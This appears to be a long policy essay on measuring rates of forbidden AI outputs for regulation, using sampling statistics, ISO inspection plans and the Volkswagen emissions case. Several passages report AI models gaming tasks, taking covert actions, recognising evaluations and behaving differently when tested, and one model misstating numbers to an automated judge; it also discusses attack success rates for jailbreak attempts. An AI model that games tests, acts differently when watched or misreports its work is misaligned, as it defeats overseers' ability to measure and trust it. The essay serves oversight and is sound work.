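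| Transcripts counted | Bad runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 hacking tests with possible internet access | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 9.2 million from the wider search, flagged for closer review | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All 481 million in the wider search | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

If each run counts as one transcript, the rate falls by a factor of about 2,900 from the top row to the bottom row, even though the number of bad runs rises. Anthropic did not present these figures as rates, and a wide search was right for its purpose of finding every incident. But a developer that had to meet a threshold would have reason to prefer the bottom row.

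A rule against blending would make the developer count each service separately, so that a low defect rate in the translation tool could not offset a high one in the chatbot. But the regulator should fix the divisions before testing. If it could divide the outputs into hundreds of small groups afterwards, some would exceed the limit by chance alone.

### Relevant requests or total use

Dilution also happens within a single service, because most people never ask for anything dangerous. If forbidden outputs come only in reply to one type of request, then:

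rate per total use = share of requests that are relevant × rate per relevant request

Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, and the model helps every time. The rate of harmful help is 100 percent of relevant requests but only 0.01 percent of total use. That is a tenth of what a threshold of 0.1 percent of total use would allow, so the developer would comply even though its model had no protection against such requests.

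Figures in system cards usually come from tests that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, so they are closer to rates per relevant request. *Section 4a* gives the rate at which Mythos Preview "hacked", or gamed, tasks on a computer screen when instructed not to as 3.8 percent, compared with 31.6 percent for the older Opus 4.6. By contrast, the "calculator hacking" rate that Williams and colleagues found in an OpenAI model after release, 0.035 percent, is a share of ordinary ChatGPT traffic. That is about a hundredth of Mythos Preview's rate, but the two rates can't be compared directly, because the behaviors differ and most ChatGPT conversations may offer no occasion for that kind of cheating.

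The rate per total use is useful because multiplying it by the amount of use gives the number of forbidden outputs that reach the public, but it is a poor measure of the model. If a news story doubles the number of people asking about weapons, the rate doubles even though the model answers the same way. The rate per relevant request would stay the same as long as the new requests resembled the old ones. It is the better choice for a legal threshold, ideally alongside a limit on the total number of forbidden outputs, which harmless traffic cannot reduce.

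This approach has two weaknesses. It leaves out forbidden replies to innocent requests, which need a separate count. It also requires someone to decide which requests are relevant, and a broad definition dilutes the rate again. If the developer counts every chemistry question as a request about weapons, a thousand homework answers can obscure one set of instructions for nerve gas. Before the developer starts counting, the regulator therefore has to define the relevant requests as carefully as the forbidden outputs.

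## Whether the tested outputs represent the outputs in use

Lot inspection assumes that the inspector draws units at random, that the units don't react to inspection, and that the inspector judges each one correctly. Even after a regulator has defined the unit, the defect and the relevant requests, a test describes an AI model's real use only if these three assumptions hold. They nearly hold for torches, but each can fail for AI models, and a larger sample does not fix the resulting errors.

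### Ordinary use and deliberate attack

A clerk can draw torches at random because the factory has already made them, but a chatbot's inputs come from its users, some of whom word their requests to get a forbidden answer. If each attempt has an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Somebody who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one success, and a simple script can send the requests.

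The true chance may be higher, because attackers adapt after each refusal, or lower, if the model refuses the same wording every time.

The *ordinary-use rate* is the share of outputs that are forbidden, given the mix of requests that users actually send. A separate quantity, the *attack rate*, is the share of attackers who get at least one forbidden output, given a stated level of skill and number of attempts.

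A single limit on the rate of forbidden replies cannot control both ordinary use and attacks. Attacks are such a small share of total use that a developer could keep forbidden replies below 0.1 percent of all replies with almost no protection against attacks. A limit strict enough for attacks would be too strict for minor failures. Keeping an attacker's chance of success below 5 percent over 1,000 independent attempts requires a success rate below about one in 19,500 per attempt. If that limit applied to every kind of forbidden reply, a chatbot that made one rude remark in 10,000 replies would breach it.

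A regulator can measure an attack rate by hiring attackers, giving each the same number of attempts and counting how many succeed. If none of 60 independent attackers succeeds, the zero-failure rule gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 5 percent on the share who would succeed. But the bound applies only to attackers like those 60, using the methods they knew at the time. A new method that spreads online can quickly make the result obsolete, even if the model hasn't changed.

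Levy and Perl could reasonably leave attacks out of their certificate, but a chatbot would need a second test for them.

### Sampling real conversations

For ordinary use, a sample of users' past conversations is the closest thing to a random draw. Williams and colleagues took this approach when they had unreleased OpenAI models write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared their forecasts with those from a more traditional test of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. When the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts from past conversations got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. The forecasts from difficult prompts got it right in seven, about as many as guessing would.

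The simulation compared less favorably with a much simpler forecast, which assumed the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. It did better in the categories where the misbehavior rate changed most, which are the ones a regulator most needs to know about.

A sample of past traffic also leaves out some users and conversations. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Somebody planning a crime has a reason to choose a temporary chat or withhold that permission. The sampled conversations also took place with an older model, and the new model adds only one reply, so the sample doesn't show how an attacker would have changed tactics after that reply.

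Very rare failures remain hard to find, since even a million simulated conversations will usually miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the riskier conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, though that works only if somebody can tell which conversations are risky.

A more basic obstacle for outside testers is that they can't see private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in ChatGPT. About 95 percent of the rates predicted from WildChat were within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

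Predictions this accurate can show which failures are common and which are rare, but they are not accurate enough to enforce a threshold. A prediction of 0.03 percent could mean a real rate of anything from about 0.003 to 0.33 percent, so the model could be far below a limit of 0.1 percent or about three times over it. For the six kinds of misbehavior most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, which contain little of the long work with software tools that agents now do.

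For agents, OpenAI argued in July 2026 that tests should match the mix and length of real runs. After incidents with a long-running model inside the company, it turned the failures it had seen into tests and found that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in use. Such tests help prevent known failures from recurring, but they don't measure how often failures occur in use, because the developer chose cases that had already gone wrong.

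### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a torch, a language model can often distinguish a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work, it labeled as tests 98.9 to 100 percent of the runs from each group of traditional tests and 5.38 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. Many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions.

Models' written reasoning also mentions evaluation when no one has asked about it. In tests designed to tempt GPT-5.2 into scheming, 26.8 percent of runs included reasoning that mentioned being evaluated, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations.

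*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Its 746 transcripts came from tests and from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older models.

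These scores show what models can do when asked directly. Assuming the models answer honestly, Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on how often models would notice a test unprompted. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Chinese models show the same trend. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that they went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching US models within a few months.

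Developers acknowledge the problem. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that new training had cut covert actions by the company's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 percent of test runs, but warned that the model's growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the result. Anthropic described Mythos 5's awareness of tests as "significant, and not always verbalized", so searching the model's written reasoning will miss some of it. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report said models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believed.

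Anthropic has also looked for this awareness inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) reports the company's figures from automated behavioral audits. A judge found internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious omission for anyone using the audit to estimate a rate.

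### Recognition can push a rate either way

In an OpenAI study from November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding work. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the reverse of the obvious fear that a model will behave well during a test and badly afterwards.

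Part of the gap seems to come from how the models interpreted the test's purpose. Those that correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts. Those that identified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions succeeded in only 22.8 percent, perhaps because they treated the warning as one of the malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases and the real cases were only roughly comparable.

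OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore help a buyer choose between two models even though it gave the wrong rate for both.

A smaller experiment found the more worrying pattern, in which a model breaks a rule less often when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by taking a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on one task, and calls it very tentative.

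Other research suggests that recognising a test sometimes makes little difference to how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

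With findings this mixed, a regulator can't apply a standard correction, such as doubling every measured rate. A larger sample wouldn't help either. Suppose a model gives forbidden answers to 0.01 percent of the requests it classifies as tests and 0.5 percent of all others. If it recognizes 90 percent of the test requests, the measured rate will be about 0.06 percent. If it mistakes 5 percent of real requests for tests, the rate in use will be about 0.48 percent, eight times as high. Testing a million requests instead of 10,000 would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.06 percent rate.

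Testers can at least check for the problem by running the same tasks with and without a statement that they are tests, as peralice did. A large difference means the measured rate is unreliable. A small difference is only weak evidence that the rate is reliable, since the model may have recognised the test both times.

Making tests more realistic also helps. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. However, OpenAI warns that newer models may detect artificial settings that earlier models did not, so developers have to keep improving their tests.

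### What Volkswagen's cars did on the test stand

Car regulators have dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The cars ran their full emissions controls during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment.

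The EPA responded by telling manufacturers that it would also test cars under conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. In 2017 the European Union began requiring road tests for new models as well as laboratory tests. Traffic and weather make road results more variable, and portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones. The EU therefore initially set the road limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars at 2.1 times the laboratory limit. This allowance protected manufacturers from failing a test by chance, but it also let cars pass when their true emissions were above the laboratory limit.

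The comparison with AI is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas a language model can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The model may then behave worse in the test. Intent would matter to a prosecutor, but a limit on the rate in actual use would apply in both cases.

The AI equivalent of a road test is to sample outputs from the service after release. These outputs come from real conversations, so the model has no test to recognise, though it may still mistake a few conversations for tests. Forbidden outputs can't be recalled after release, so a regulator could limit the harm by restricting a new model to a small number of users until the first samples have been collected. The regulator would also need access to private conversations, or an auditor it trusted to read them.

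Laboratory tests would still be needed for attacks, which are too rare in ordinary traffic for a random sample to measure, and for dangers too serious to discover after release.

### When the judge makes mistakes

An instrument can measure nitrogen oxides, but deciding whether a reply is forbidden takes judgment. People are too slow and expensive to read millions of replies, so developers usually have another language model judge them. Even a fairly accurate judge can give badly misleading results when forbidden replies are rare.

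Suppose 0.1 percent of a chatbot's outputs are forbidden, and the judge catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of the permitted ones. Out of a million outputs, the judge would on average catch 900 forbidden ones, miss 100, and wrongly flag 9,990 permitted ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
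| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags about 1.1 percent of outputs, 11 times the true rate, and about 92 percent of its flags are false. The judge would still flag 1 percent of a perfect chatbot's outputs, ten times a threshold of 0.1 percent.

If p is the true rate, s is the share of forbidden outputs that the judge catches, and f is the share of permitted outputs that it wrongly flags, then:

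flagged rate = sp + f(1 − p)

A tester who knows s and f can work backwards to the true rate:

p = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) gives 0.001, or 0.1 percent, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to f. If the tester believes the judge flags 1 percent of permitted outputs but it really flags 1.1 percent, the estimate more than doubles, to 0.21 percent. If it really flags 0.9 percent, the estimate is slightly below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

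A judge can be inaccurate even when two of its measurements agree. Williams and colleagues used the same automated judges for their forecasts and for the rates measured after release. If a judge missed half of all forbidden replies both times, the forecast could match the outcome perfectly while both were half the true rate. Outside testers may be at a further disadvantage because they usually can't read a model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from their judge, the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled in cases where the model concealed its uncertainty.

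### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a way to use such a judge without assuming that its labels are correct. People label a small random sample of outputs, called the *calibration set*, and the judge labels the same outputs. Comparing the two sets of labels gives estimates of s and f. The judge then labels a much larger sample on its own, and the model passes only if the flagged rate is below a critical value.

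To find that value, the tester first calculates the flagged rate, q, that a model exactly at the legal limit, T, would have:

q = sT + f(1 − T)

The tester then subtracts a margin for chance. If people labeled b forbidden and g permitted outputs, and the judge labeled n outputs on its own, the critical value for a 5 percent risk of passing a model at the limit is:

q − 1.645 × √[q(1 − q)/n + T²s(1 − s)/b + (1 − T)²f(1 − f)/g]

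The first term under the square root allows for chance variation in the large sample. The other two allow for errors in the estimates of s and f, so the test becomes stricter when the calibration set is small.

In one set of simulations, Feng and colleagues used a limit of 25 percent, with 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from the judge. If the calibration set contains 25 forbidden outputs, and the judge catches 90 percent of forbidden outputs and wrongly flags 10 percent of permitted ones, the judge would flag 30 percent of the outputs of a model at the limit. The critical value for the share of outputs flagged is only 25.0 percent, so a model has an even chance of passing if its true rate is about 18.8 percent.

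If the tester knew s and f exactly, the critical value would be 29.2 percent, and a model with a true rate of 24.1 percent would have an even chance of passing. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap". Nearly all the margin in this example comes from the small calibration set, so labeling more outputs by hand would help far more than running the judge on another 10,000.

They tested the method on two collections of online comments, which small language models classified as toxic or not, and on a collection of chatbot replies. It kept the risk of passing a bad model near the intended 5 percent. With an accurate judge, it passed good models more often than a test using only the human labels, but with a poor judge it could pass them less often. A rival method, which uses the judge's labels to refine the human estimate without modeling the judge's errors, usually passed more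 good models. Neither method matched a test in which s and f were known.

The method is much less useful for rare failures. With a limit of 0.1 percent and the judge from the table, the tester has to distinguish a flagged rate of 1 percent, which a perfect model would have, from 1.089 percent. People would have to label about 34,000 permitted outputs to estimate f precisely enough, and even a perfect model would then pass only about half the time. It would be less work for people to read 3,000 outputs themselves. If they found nothing forbidden, the zero-failure rule would put the upper bound at 0.1 percent. Feng and colleagues also warn that their formula, which relies on a normal distribution, may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

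At low rates, the judge works better as a filter for human reviewers. To test the same limit, it could screen about 3,330 outputs and pass the ones it flags, about 33, to people to read. If none of those is truly forbidden, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 percent, because a model at that rate would probably have produced at least one forbidden output that the judge caught. The judge's false flags then add some reading time but don't distort the result.

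This shortcut depends on the judge catching 90 percent of forbidden outputs. A random sample of 1,000 outputs contains about one forbidden output, too few to measure the catch rate, so the tester has to check the judge against a separate collection of known cases. If the judge catches 90 out of 100, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 84 percent, and the tester should screen about 3,600 outputs to allow for that. The larger risk is that the known cases are easier to spot than the forbidden outputs the model will produce. If the judge catches only 30 percent of the model's forbidden outputs, a clean result from 3,600 outputs supports an upper bound of about 0.28 percent on their rate.

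The reviewers can make mistakes too. People disagree about whether a borderline reply is hateful or dangerous, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet account for this disagreement. The model can also mislead the people checking it. When peralice first looked at runs that an automated judge had flagged as cheating by Fable 5.2, the model's explanations were so convincing that the judge seemed wrong. A closer look at the code showed that the judge was right and that Fable 5.2 had misstated the numbers it used.

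## Clearing a threshold and proving a breach

Even with a random sample and a judge who makes no mistakes, a regulator needs a rule for turning a count of forbidden outputs into a decision. Suppose the law tolerates a rate of 0.1 percent and 0.12 percent of the sampled outputs are forbidden. The model's true rate may exceed the limit, or it may be within the limit and the sample may include more forbidden outputs by chance. The legal limit alone doesn't determine whether the developer must prove compliance or the regulator must prove a breach.

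### Three uses of one limit

A rule can require the developer to show that the model's rate of forbidden outputs is below the limit. The model then passes only if its sample contains so few forbidden outputs that a model at the limit would rarely do as well. If the sample is inconclusive, the model fails. The regulator caps the consumer's risk, which here is the chance that a model at the limit passes, so the limit works like the limiting quality in lot inspection.

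A rule can instead make an accuser show that the rate is above the limit. The accuser wins only if the sample contains so many forbidden outputs that a model at the limit would rarely produce as many. An inconclusive sample therefore favors the developer. The regulator caps the producer's risk at the limit, so the limit works more like an AQL.

In a plain comparison, a model fails if its rate in the sample exceeds the limit, much as the FDA compares an average insect fragment count with its action level for chocolate. This method doesn't cap the risk of passing a model whose true rate is over the limit, or the risk of failing one whose true rate is under it. A model whose true rate is exactly at the limit passes roughly half the time.

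A law that says "no more than 0.1 percent" could mean any of these. Feng and colleagues explicitly choose one of them for their certification test. They assume that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit, and certify the model only if the data refute this. A model that fails the test may still comply with the limit, because failing shows only that its developer hasn't proved compliance.

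### Buying a single lot

A buyer who receives only one lot can't rely on the switching rules that detect a poor supplier over time. When ISO published its first plans for isolated lots in 1985, it noted that companies were using AQL plans in isolation and still claiming "AQL" protection. Under the current version, ISO 2859-2 (2020), the buyer names a limiting quality, and ISO's tables give a plan with a consumer's risk of about 10 percent.

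In one of ISO's examples, a company buys packs of ten screws for bookcase kits and sets a limiting quality of 3.15 percent for packs with the wrong number of screws. For a lot of 1,250 packs, the plan is to inspect 125 and accept the lot if at most one is defective. The consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a lot at the limiting quality, is 8.6 percent. The supplier has a 95 percent chance of acceptance only if no more than about 0.31 percent of its packs are defective, a tenth of the stated limit. If the supplier delivers all 5,000 packs as one lot, the plan is to inspect 200 and allow at most three defective packs. The supplier then has about the same chance of acceptance with a defect rate of 0.7 percent, but the consumer's risk rises to 12 percent.

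ISO says that the producer's risk never exceeds 5 percent, but this holds only at the defect rate that the tables list for each plan. For many zero-acceptance plans the listed rate is zero, so a supplier with even one defective unit in the lot may face a risk above 5 percent.

These tables don't list a limit of 0.1 percent, so an AI regulator using them would have to take the next lower value, 0.08 percent. For the largest lots, those of more than 500,000 units, the plan is to sample 2,876 units and accept the lot only if none is defective. A model at 0.1 percent would pass about 6 percent of the time, and a model at half that rate only 24 percent. To pass 95 percent of the time, a model would need a rate of about one in 56,000.

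The 1985 edition also covered sales in which the supplier sees the lot as part of a series but the customer receives only that lot. For these sales, ISO calculated the consumer's risk from the single lot and the producer's risk from the supplier's process. A developer that releases many versions of a model and a hospital that buys one of them are in much the same position.

### Auditing a declared rate

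In ISO 2859-4 (2020), the supplier declares a defect rate and an auditor checks it. ISO warns against using its ordinary acceptance plans for such audits, because those plans balance the two risks for decisions about releasing goods. An audit can end in a formal finding that the declaration was wrong, so the audit plans mainly protect the supplier. At the three main levels of testing, the chance of contradicting a correct declaration is, with few exceptions, below 5 percent.

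For a declared rate of 0.1 percent, the middle of the three levels requires 802 units, and the auditor contradicts the declaration on finding three or more defectives. If the supplier's true rate is exactly 0.1 percent, the auditor has a 4.8 percent chance of wrongly contradicting it. In the 2002 edition, which used 800 units, ISO reported a 10 percent chance of missing a false declaration when the true rate was 6.64 times the declared one. The lightest level tests 317 units and has the same chance of missing a true rate about 12 times the declared one. The heaviest tests 1,252 units and has that chance at about five times the declared rate.

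The table compares this audit with the isolated-lot plan. Both start from a limit of 0.1 percent.

| True defect rate | Accepted as an isolated lot (2,876, 0) | Declaration survives the audit (802, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05% | 24% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 78% |
| 0.5% | almost none | 24% |

A supplier at half the limit usually fails the isolated-lot test, but the audit usually passes even a supplier at twice the limit. The plans differ in sample size, but a larger audit would still usually pass a supplier at the limit.

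When an audit does not reject a supplier's declared rate, ISO tells the auditors to say "we have not, in this limited sample, found strong evidence of nonconformance", but in the same document it tells them to classify the population as conforming. Only the cautious wording is accurate, because 78 percent of suppliers whose true rate is twice the declared rate would also be classified as conforming. An AI developer that passed such an audit could not honestly advertise that the auditor had confirmed its rate.

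ISO requires a sound basis for the declared rate and forbids these plans when the supplier estimated the rate from a sample of the same goods. Many published AI rates come from that kind of sample. Suppose a developer finds one forbidden output in 1,000 tests and declares a rate of 0.1 percent. The true rate could easily be 0.3 percent, in which case the audit would contradict the developer's honest estimate 43 percent of the time. Declaring the 95 percent upper bound, about 0.47 percent, would be safer.

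### When failing the test makes the product unlawful

The US rule on medical gloves ties a legal offence directly to a sampling plan. The FDA issued it in 1990 because leaking gloves could expose health workers and patients to HIV and other blood-borne infections. Under *Part 800* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), an inspector fills each sampled glove with a litre of water and checks for leaks immediately and again after two minutes. Tears and other visible faults that could let fluid through also count as defects, but a glove with several defects is counted only once.

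The FDA takes its sample sizes and limits for medical gloves from ISO 2859. The AQL is 1.5 percent for surgeons' gloves and 2.5 percent for examination gloves. The FDA tightened its limits to these figures in a 2006 amendment, to match those of ISO and ASTM. From a lot of 501 to 1,200 gloves, the inspector tests 80. Four defective surgeons' gloves, or six defective examination gloves, make the lot adulterated. For lots of more than 1,200, the inspector tests in up to seven stages, and a very bad lot can fail at the first.

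A lot that fails the test is adulterated under the rule, whether or not its true defect rate is above 1.5 percent, so its owner gains little by arguing that the sample was unlucky. The tomato paste cannery tried a similar argument about measurement error in court, and the judges had to guess what allowance the limit contained. Anyone can calculate the allowance in the glove rule. A lot of surgeons' gloves with exactly 1.5 percent defective fails the 80-glove test about 3 percent of the time.

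The same calculation shows how much risk the rule leaves with the people who wear the gloves. The four defectives in 80 needed to reject a lot amount to 5 percent, more than three times the AQL. A lot with 3 percent defective passes 78 percent of the time, and one with 8 percent defective still passes 11 percent of the time. The rule treats the 1.5 percent figure much as ISO treats a declared rate, rejecting a lot only when the evidence against it is fairly strong, even though the figure looks like a maximum. It also lacks the switching rules that would protect buyers over a series of lots, though FDA's *Surveillance and Detention Without Physical Examination* covers detaining some gloves without testing them.

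The FDA may seize an adulterated lot or detain it at the border. It can then let the owner try to bring the gloves up to standard, but an independent laboratory must retest them under a tightened plan. Under that plan, three defectives in a sample of 80 surgeons' gloves are enough for rejection. A lot that still has 3 percent defective passes the retest 57 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under the original plan.

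An AI law could define a breach in the same way, as a set number of forbidden outputs in a specified test. A court would then not have to decide what the true rate was. However, the law would also have to specify the prompts, the settings and the method of judging outputs. A developer could tune its model to that test, whereas a glove factory can do little to pass a water test except make gloves that hold water.

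### One forbidden output in 1,000

Suppose the law sets a limit of one forbidden output in 1,000, and a tester examines 10,000 outputs. Assume for simplicity that the outputs are independent and that the judge makes no errors. A model exactly at the limit would produce ten forbidden outputs on average.

By the binomial formula, a model at the limit produces four or fewer forbidden outputs 2.9 percent of the time, and five or fewer 6.7 percent of the time. A developer who must prove compliance with no more than a 5 percent risk of error can therefore have at most four forbidden outputs. The same model produces 16 or more 4.9 percent of the time, and 15 or more 8.3 percent of the time, so an accuser held to the same risk of error needs at least 16 to prove a breach.

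Any count from five to 15 proves neither compliance nor breach. At seven, the sample rate is below the limit, but the developer can't prove compliance. At 12, the sample rate is above the limit, but an accuser can't prove a breach. Simply comparing the sample rate with the limit would pass the model with seven and fail the one with 12.

The table gives the chance of each result for several true rates. The last column shows how often a plain comparison would pass the model, which happens when the model produces ten or fewer forbidden outputs.

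| True rate | Proves compliance (0–4) | Proves neither (5–15) | Proves breach (16 or more) | Passes a plain comparison (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 95% | 5% | almost none | almost 100% |
| 0.05% | 44% | 56% | under 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 92% | 5% | 58% |
| 0.15% | 0.1% | 57% | 43% | 12% |
| 0.2% | under 0.1% | 16% | 84% | 1% |

A developer whose model is at half the legal limit proves compliance only 44 percent of the time, even though the test is fairly large. To succeed 95 percent of the time, the developer needs a model with a rate of about 0.02 percent, a fifth of the limit. An accuser proves a breach 84 percent of the time when a model is at twice the limit. The accuser does better because doubling the rate adds ten expected forbidden outputs, while halving it removes only five.

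In this table, the plain comparison gives the right answer about 99 percent of the time for models at half or twice the limit, and it never leaves a case undecided. A regulator with a sample this large could reasonably use it if a rate slightly above the limit does little extra harm. But it doesn't guarantee a low error rate for models near the limit, and it becomes unreliable when the sample is small. With 1,000 outputs, it would pass 41 percent of models at twice the limit.

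### What more testing changes

A larger sample narrows the range of results that prove neither side's case. The thresholds in the next table keep each side's risk of error at 5 percent or less.

| Outputs tested | Counts that prove compliance | Counts that prove neither | Counts that prove breach | Model at half the limit proves compliance | Model at twice the limit proved in breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
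| 1,000 | none | 0–3 | 4 or more | never | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 1–6 | 7 or more | 22% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0–4 | 5–15 | 16 or more | 44% | 84% |
| 30,000 | 0–20 | 21–39 | 40 or more | 92% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 0–83 | 84–117 | 118 or more | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The undecided sample rates run from 0.05 to 0.15 percent with 10,000 outputs and from 0.084 to 0.117 percent with 100,000, a range about a third as wide. The range never disappears, and the sample rate of a model exactly at the limit will fall within it about nine times in ten, however many outputs the tester examines.

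More testing can partly replace a better model. A developer that tests 10,000 outputs needs a true rate of about 0.02 percent to have a 95 percent chance of proving compliance. If it tests 100,000, a rate of about 0.07 percent is enough. Paying for the extra tests may be cheaper than reducing the rate by another two-thirds. A small company that can't afford many tests would have to build a safer model than a large one to get the same approval.

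The burden of proof also determines who benefits from a small test. No result from a test of 1,000 outputs can prove compliance, so a developer that must prove it has good reason to permit more testing. If an accuser must prove a breach, the same test favors the developer, because it fails to prove one 86 percent of the time when a model's rate is twice the limit. A rule that puts the burden on an accuser therefore needs to guarantee access to enough outputs, or developers could avoid an adverse finding by restricting the test.

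### What to do with an undecided result

The simplest response is to test again, but repeated testing needs restrictions. Suppose a developer's model is exactly at the limit, and the developer may run a fresh test of 10,000 outputs whenever it fails to prove compliance. It has a 2.9 percent chance of proving compliance on each test and about a 26 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten tests. A regulator that retested the same model in this way would have about a 39 percent chance of proving a breach within ten tests. The party that wants another test should not be able to discard the earlier results.

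Product rules restrict retests for a similar reason. Under ISO 2859-2, a supplier can resubmit a rejected lot only if all the interested parties agree and the purchaser is satisfied that the lot now has few enough defectives, for example after rework. The parties must also agree before the first test what will happen to a lot that fails. The glove rule goes further by requiring an independent laboratory and a stricter plan. For an AI model, rework would mean a real change, such as retraining or a new filter.

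If the model hasn't changed, the tester can pool the results, as in double sampling. Suppose the regulator clears a model with four or fewer forbidden outputs in the first 10,000, and otherwise tests another 10,000 and clears the model if the total is 11 or fewer. A model at the limit has a 4.3 percent chance of being cleared over both stages. A model at half the limit passes 73 percent of the time instead of 44 percent, and many of the best models need only the first stage.

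The total of 11 has to be slightly stricter than the 12 that a single test of 20,000 would allow, because the model gets two chances to pass. A regulator that wants two chances to prove a breach must also use stricter thresholds. For example, it could find a breach at 18 forbidden outputs in the first stage or 29 in total. A model at the limit would then have less than a 5 percent chance of being wrongly found in breach over both stages.

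The regulator can also restrict the model's use while it collects more evidence. If ten of the first 10,000 outputs are forbidden, the true rate is probably below about 0.17 percent (the 95 percent upper bound). A trial release of 100,000 outputs would then probably produce no more than about 170 forbidden outputs, allowing for chance variation. Whether 170 is acceptable depends on the harm. It may be tolerable for insults but would not be for usable weapon instructions.

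Neither response can settle every case, since a model may be so close to the limit that no practical number of tests can show whether it exceeds it. The rule therefore has to presume against one side. If it presumes against the developer, the model stays off the market until the question is resolved, which in effect puts the burden of proof on the developer. If it presumes against the accuser, the model stays in use. If the law doesn't specify a presumption, the official or judge who handles the first difficult case has to choose one.

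### Licensing a model and accusing a state

There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the developer before release. The developer has the model, can run many tests and can fix the faults it finds, while the regulator can't recall forbidden outputs once people have read them. Wrongly refusing release mainly causes delay. The delay can be serious if the model would have helped people, but the developer can usually shorten it by testing more.

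Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes the law stricter than its stated limit. A regulator that wants developers to achieve a rate of 0.1 percent, and expects them to test 10,000 outputs, will reject most models whose true rate is 0.05 percent. It should either disclose this or set the legal limit higher.

After release, the same regulator may want to fine a developer for exceeding the limit. Fining a developer means accusing it of breaking the law, so it seems fairer for the regulator to have to prove the breach. A developer with seven forbidden outputs in 10,000 could then be refused a licence for a new model but escape a fine for an old one. These outcomes are consistent because a mistaken refusal does different harm from a mistaken punishment.

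An accusation between states calls for still more caution. Suppose two governments agree that chatbots in their countries will stay below one forbidden output in 1,000, and each may test the other's public services. A false accusation could lead to retaliation or end the agreement, and there may be no shared court to correct it. The governments might accept only a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly accusing a state whose chatbot is exactly at the limit. In a test of 10,000 outputs, the accuser would then need to find 22 forbidden ones instead of 16. If the chatbot's true rate were twice the limit, the test would prove a breach only 36 percent of the time, instead of 84 percent.

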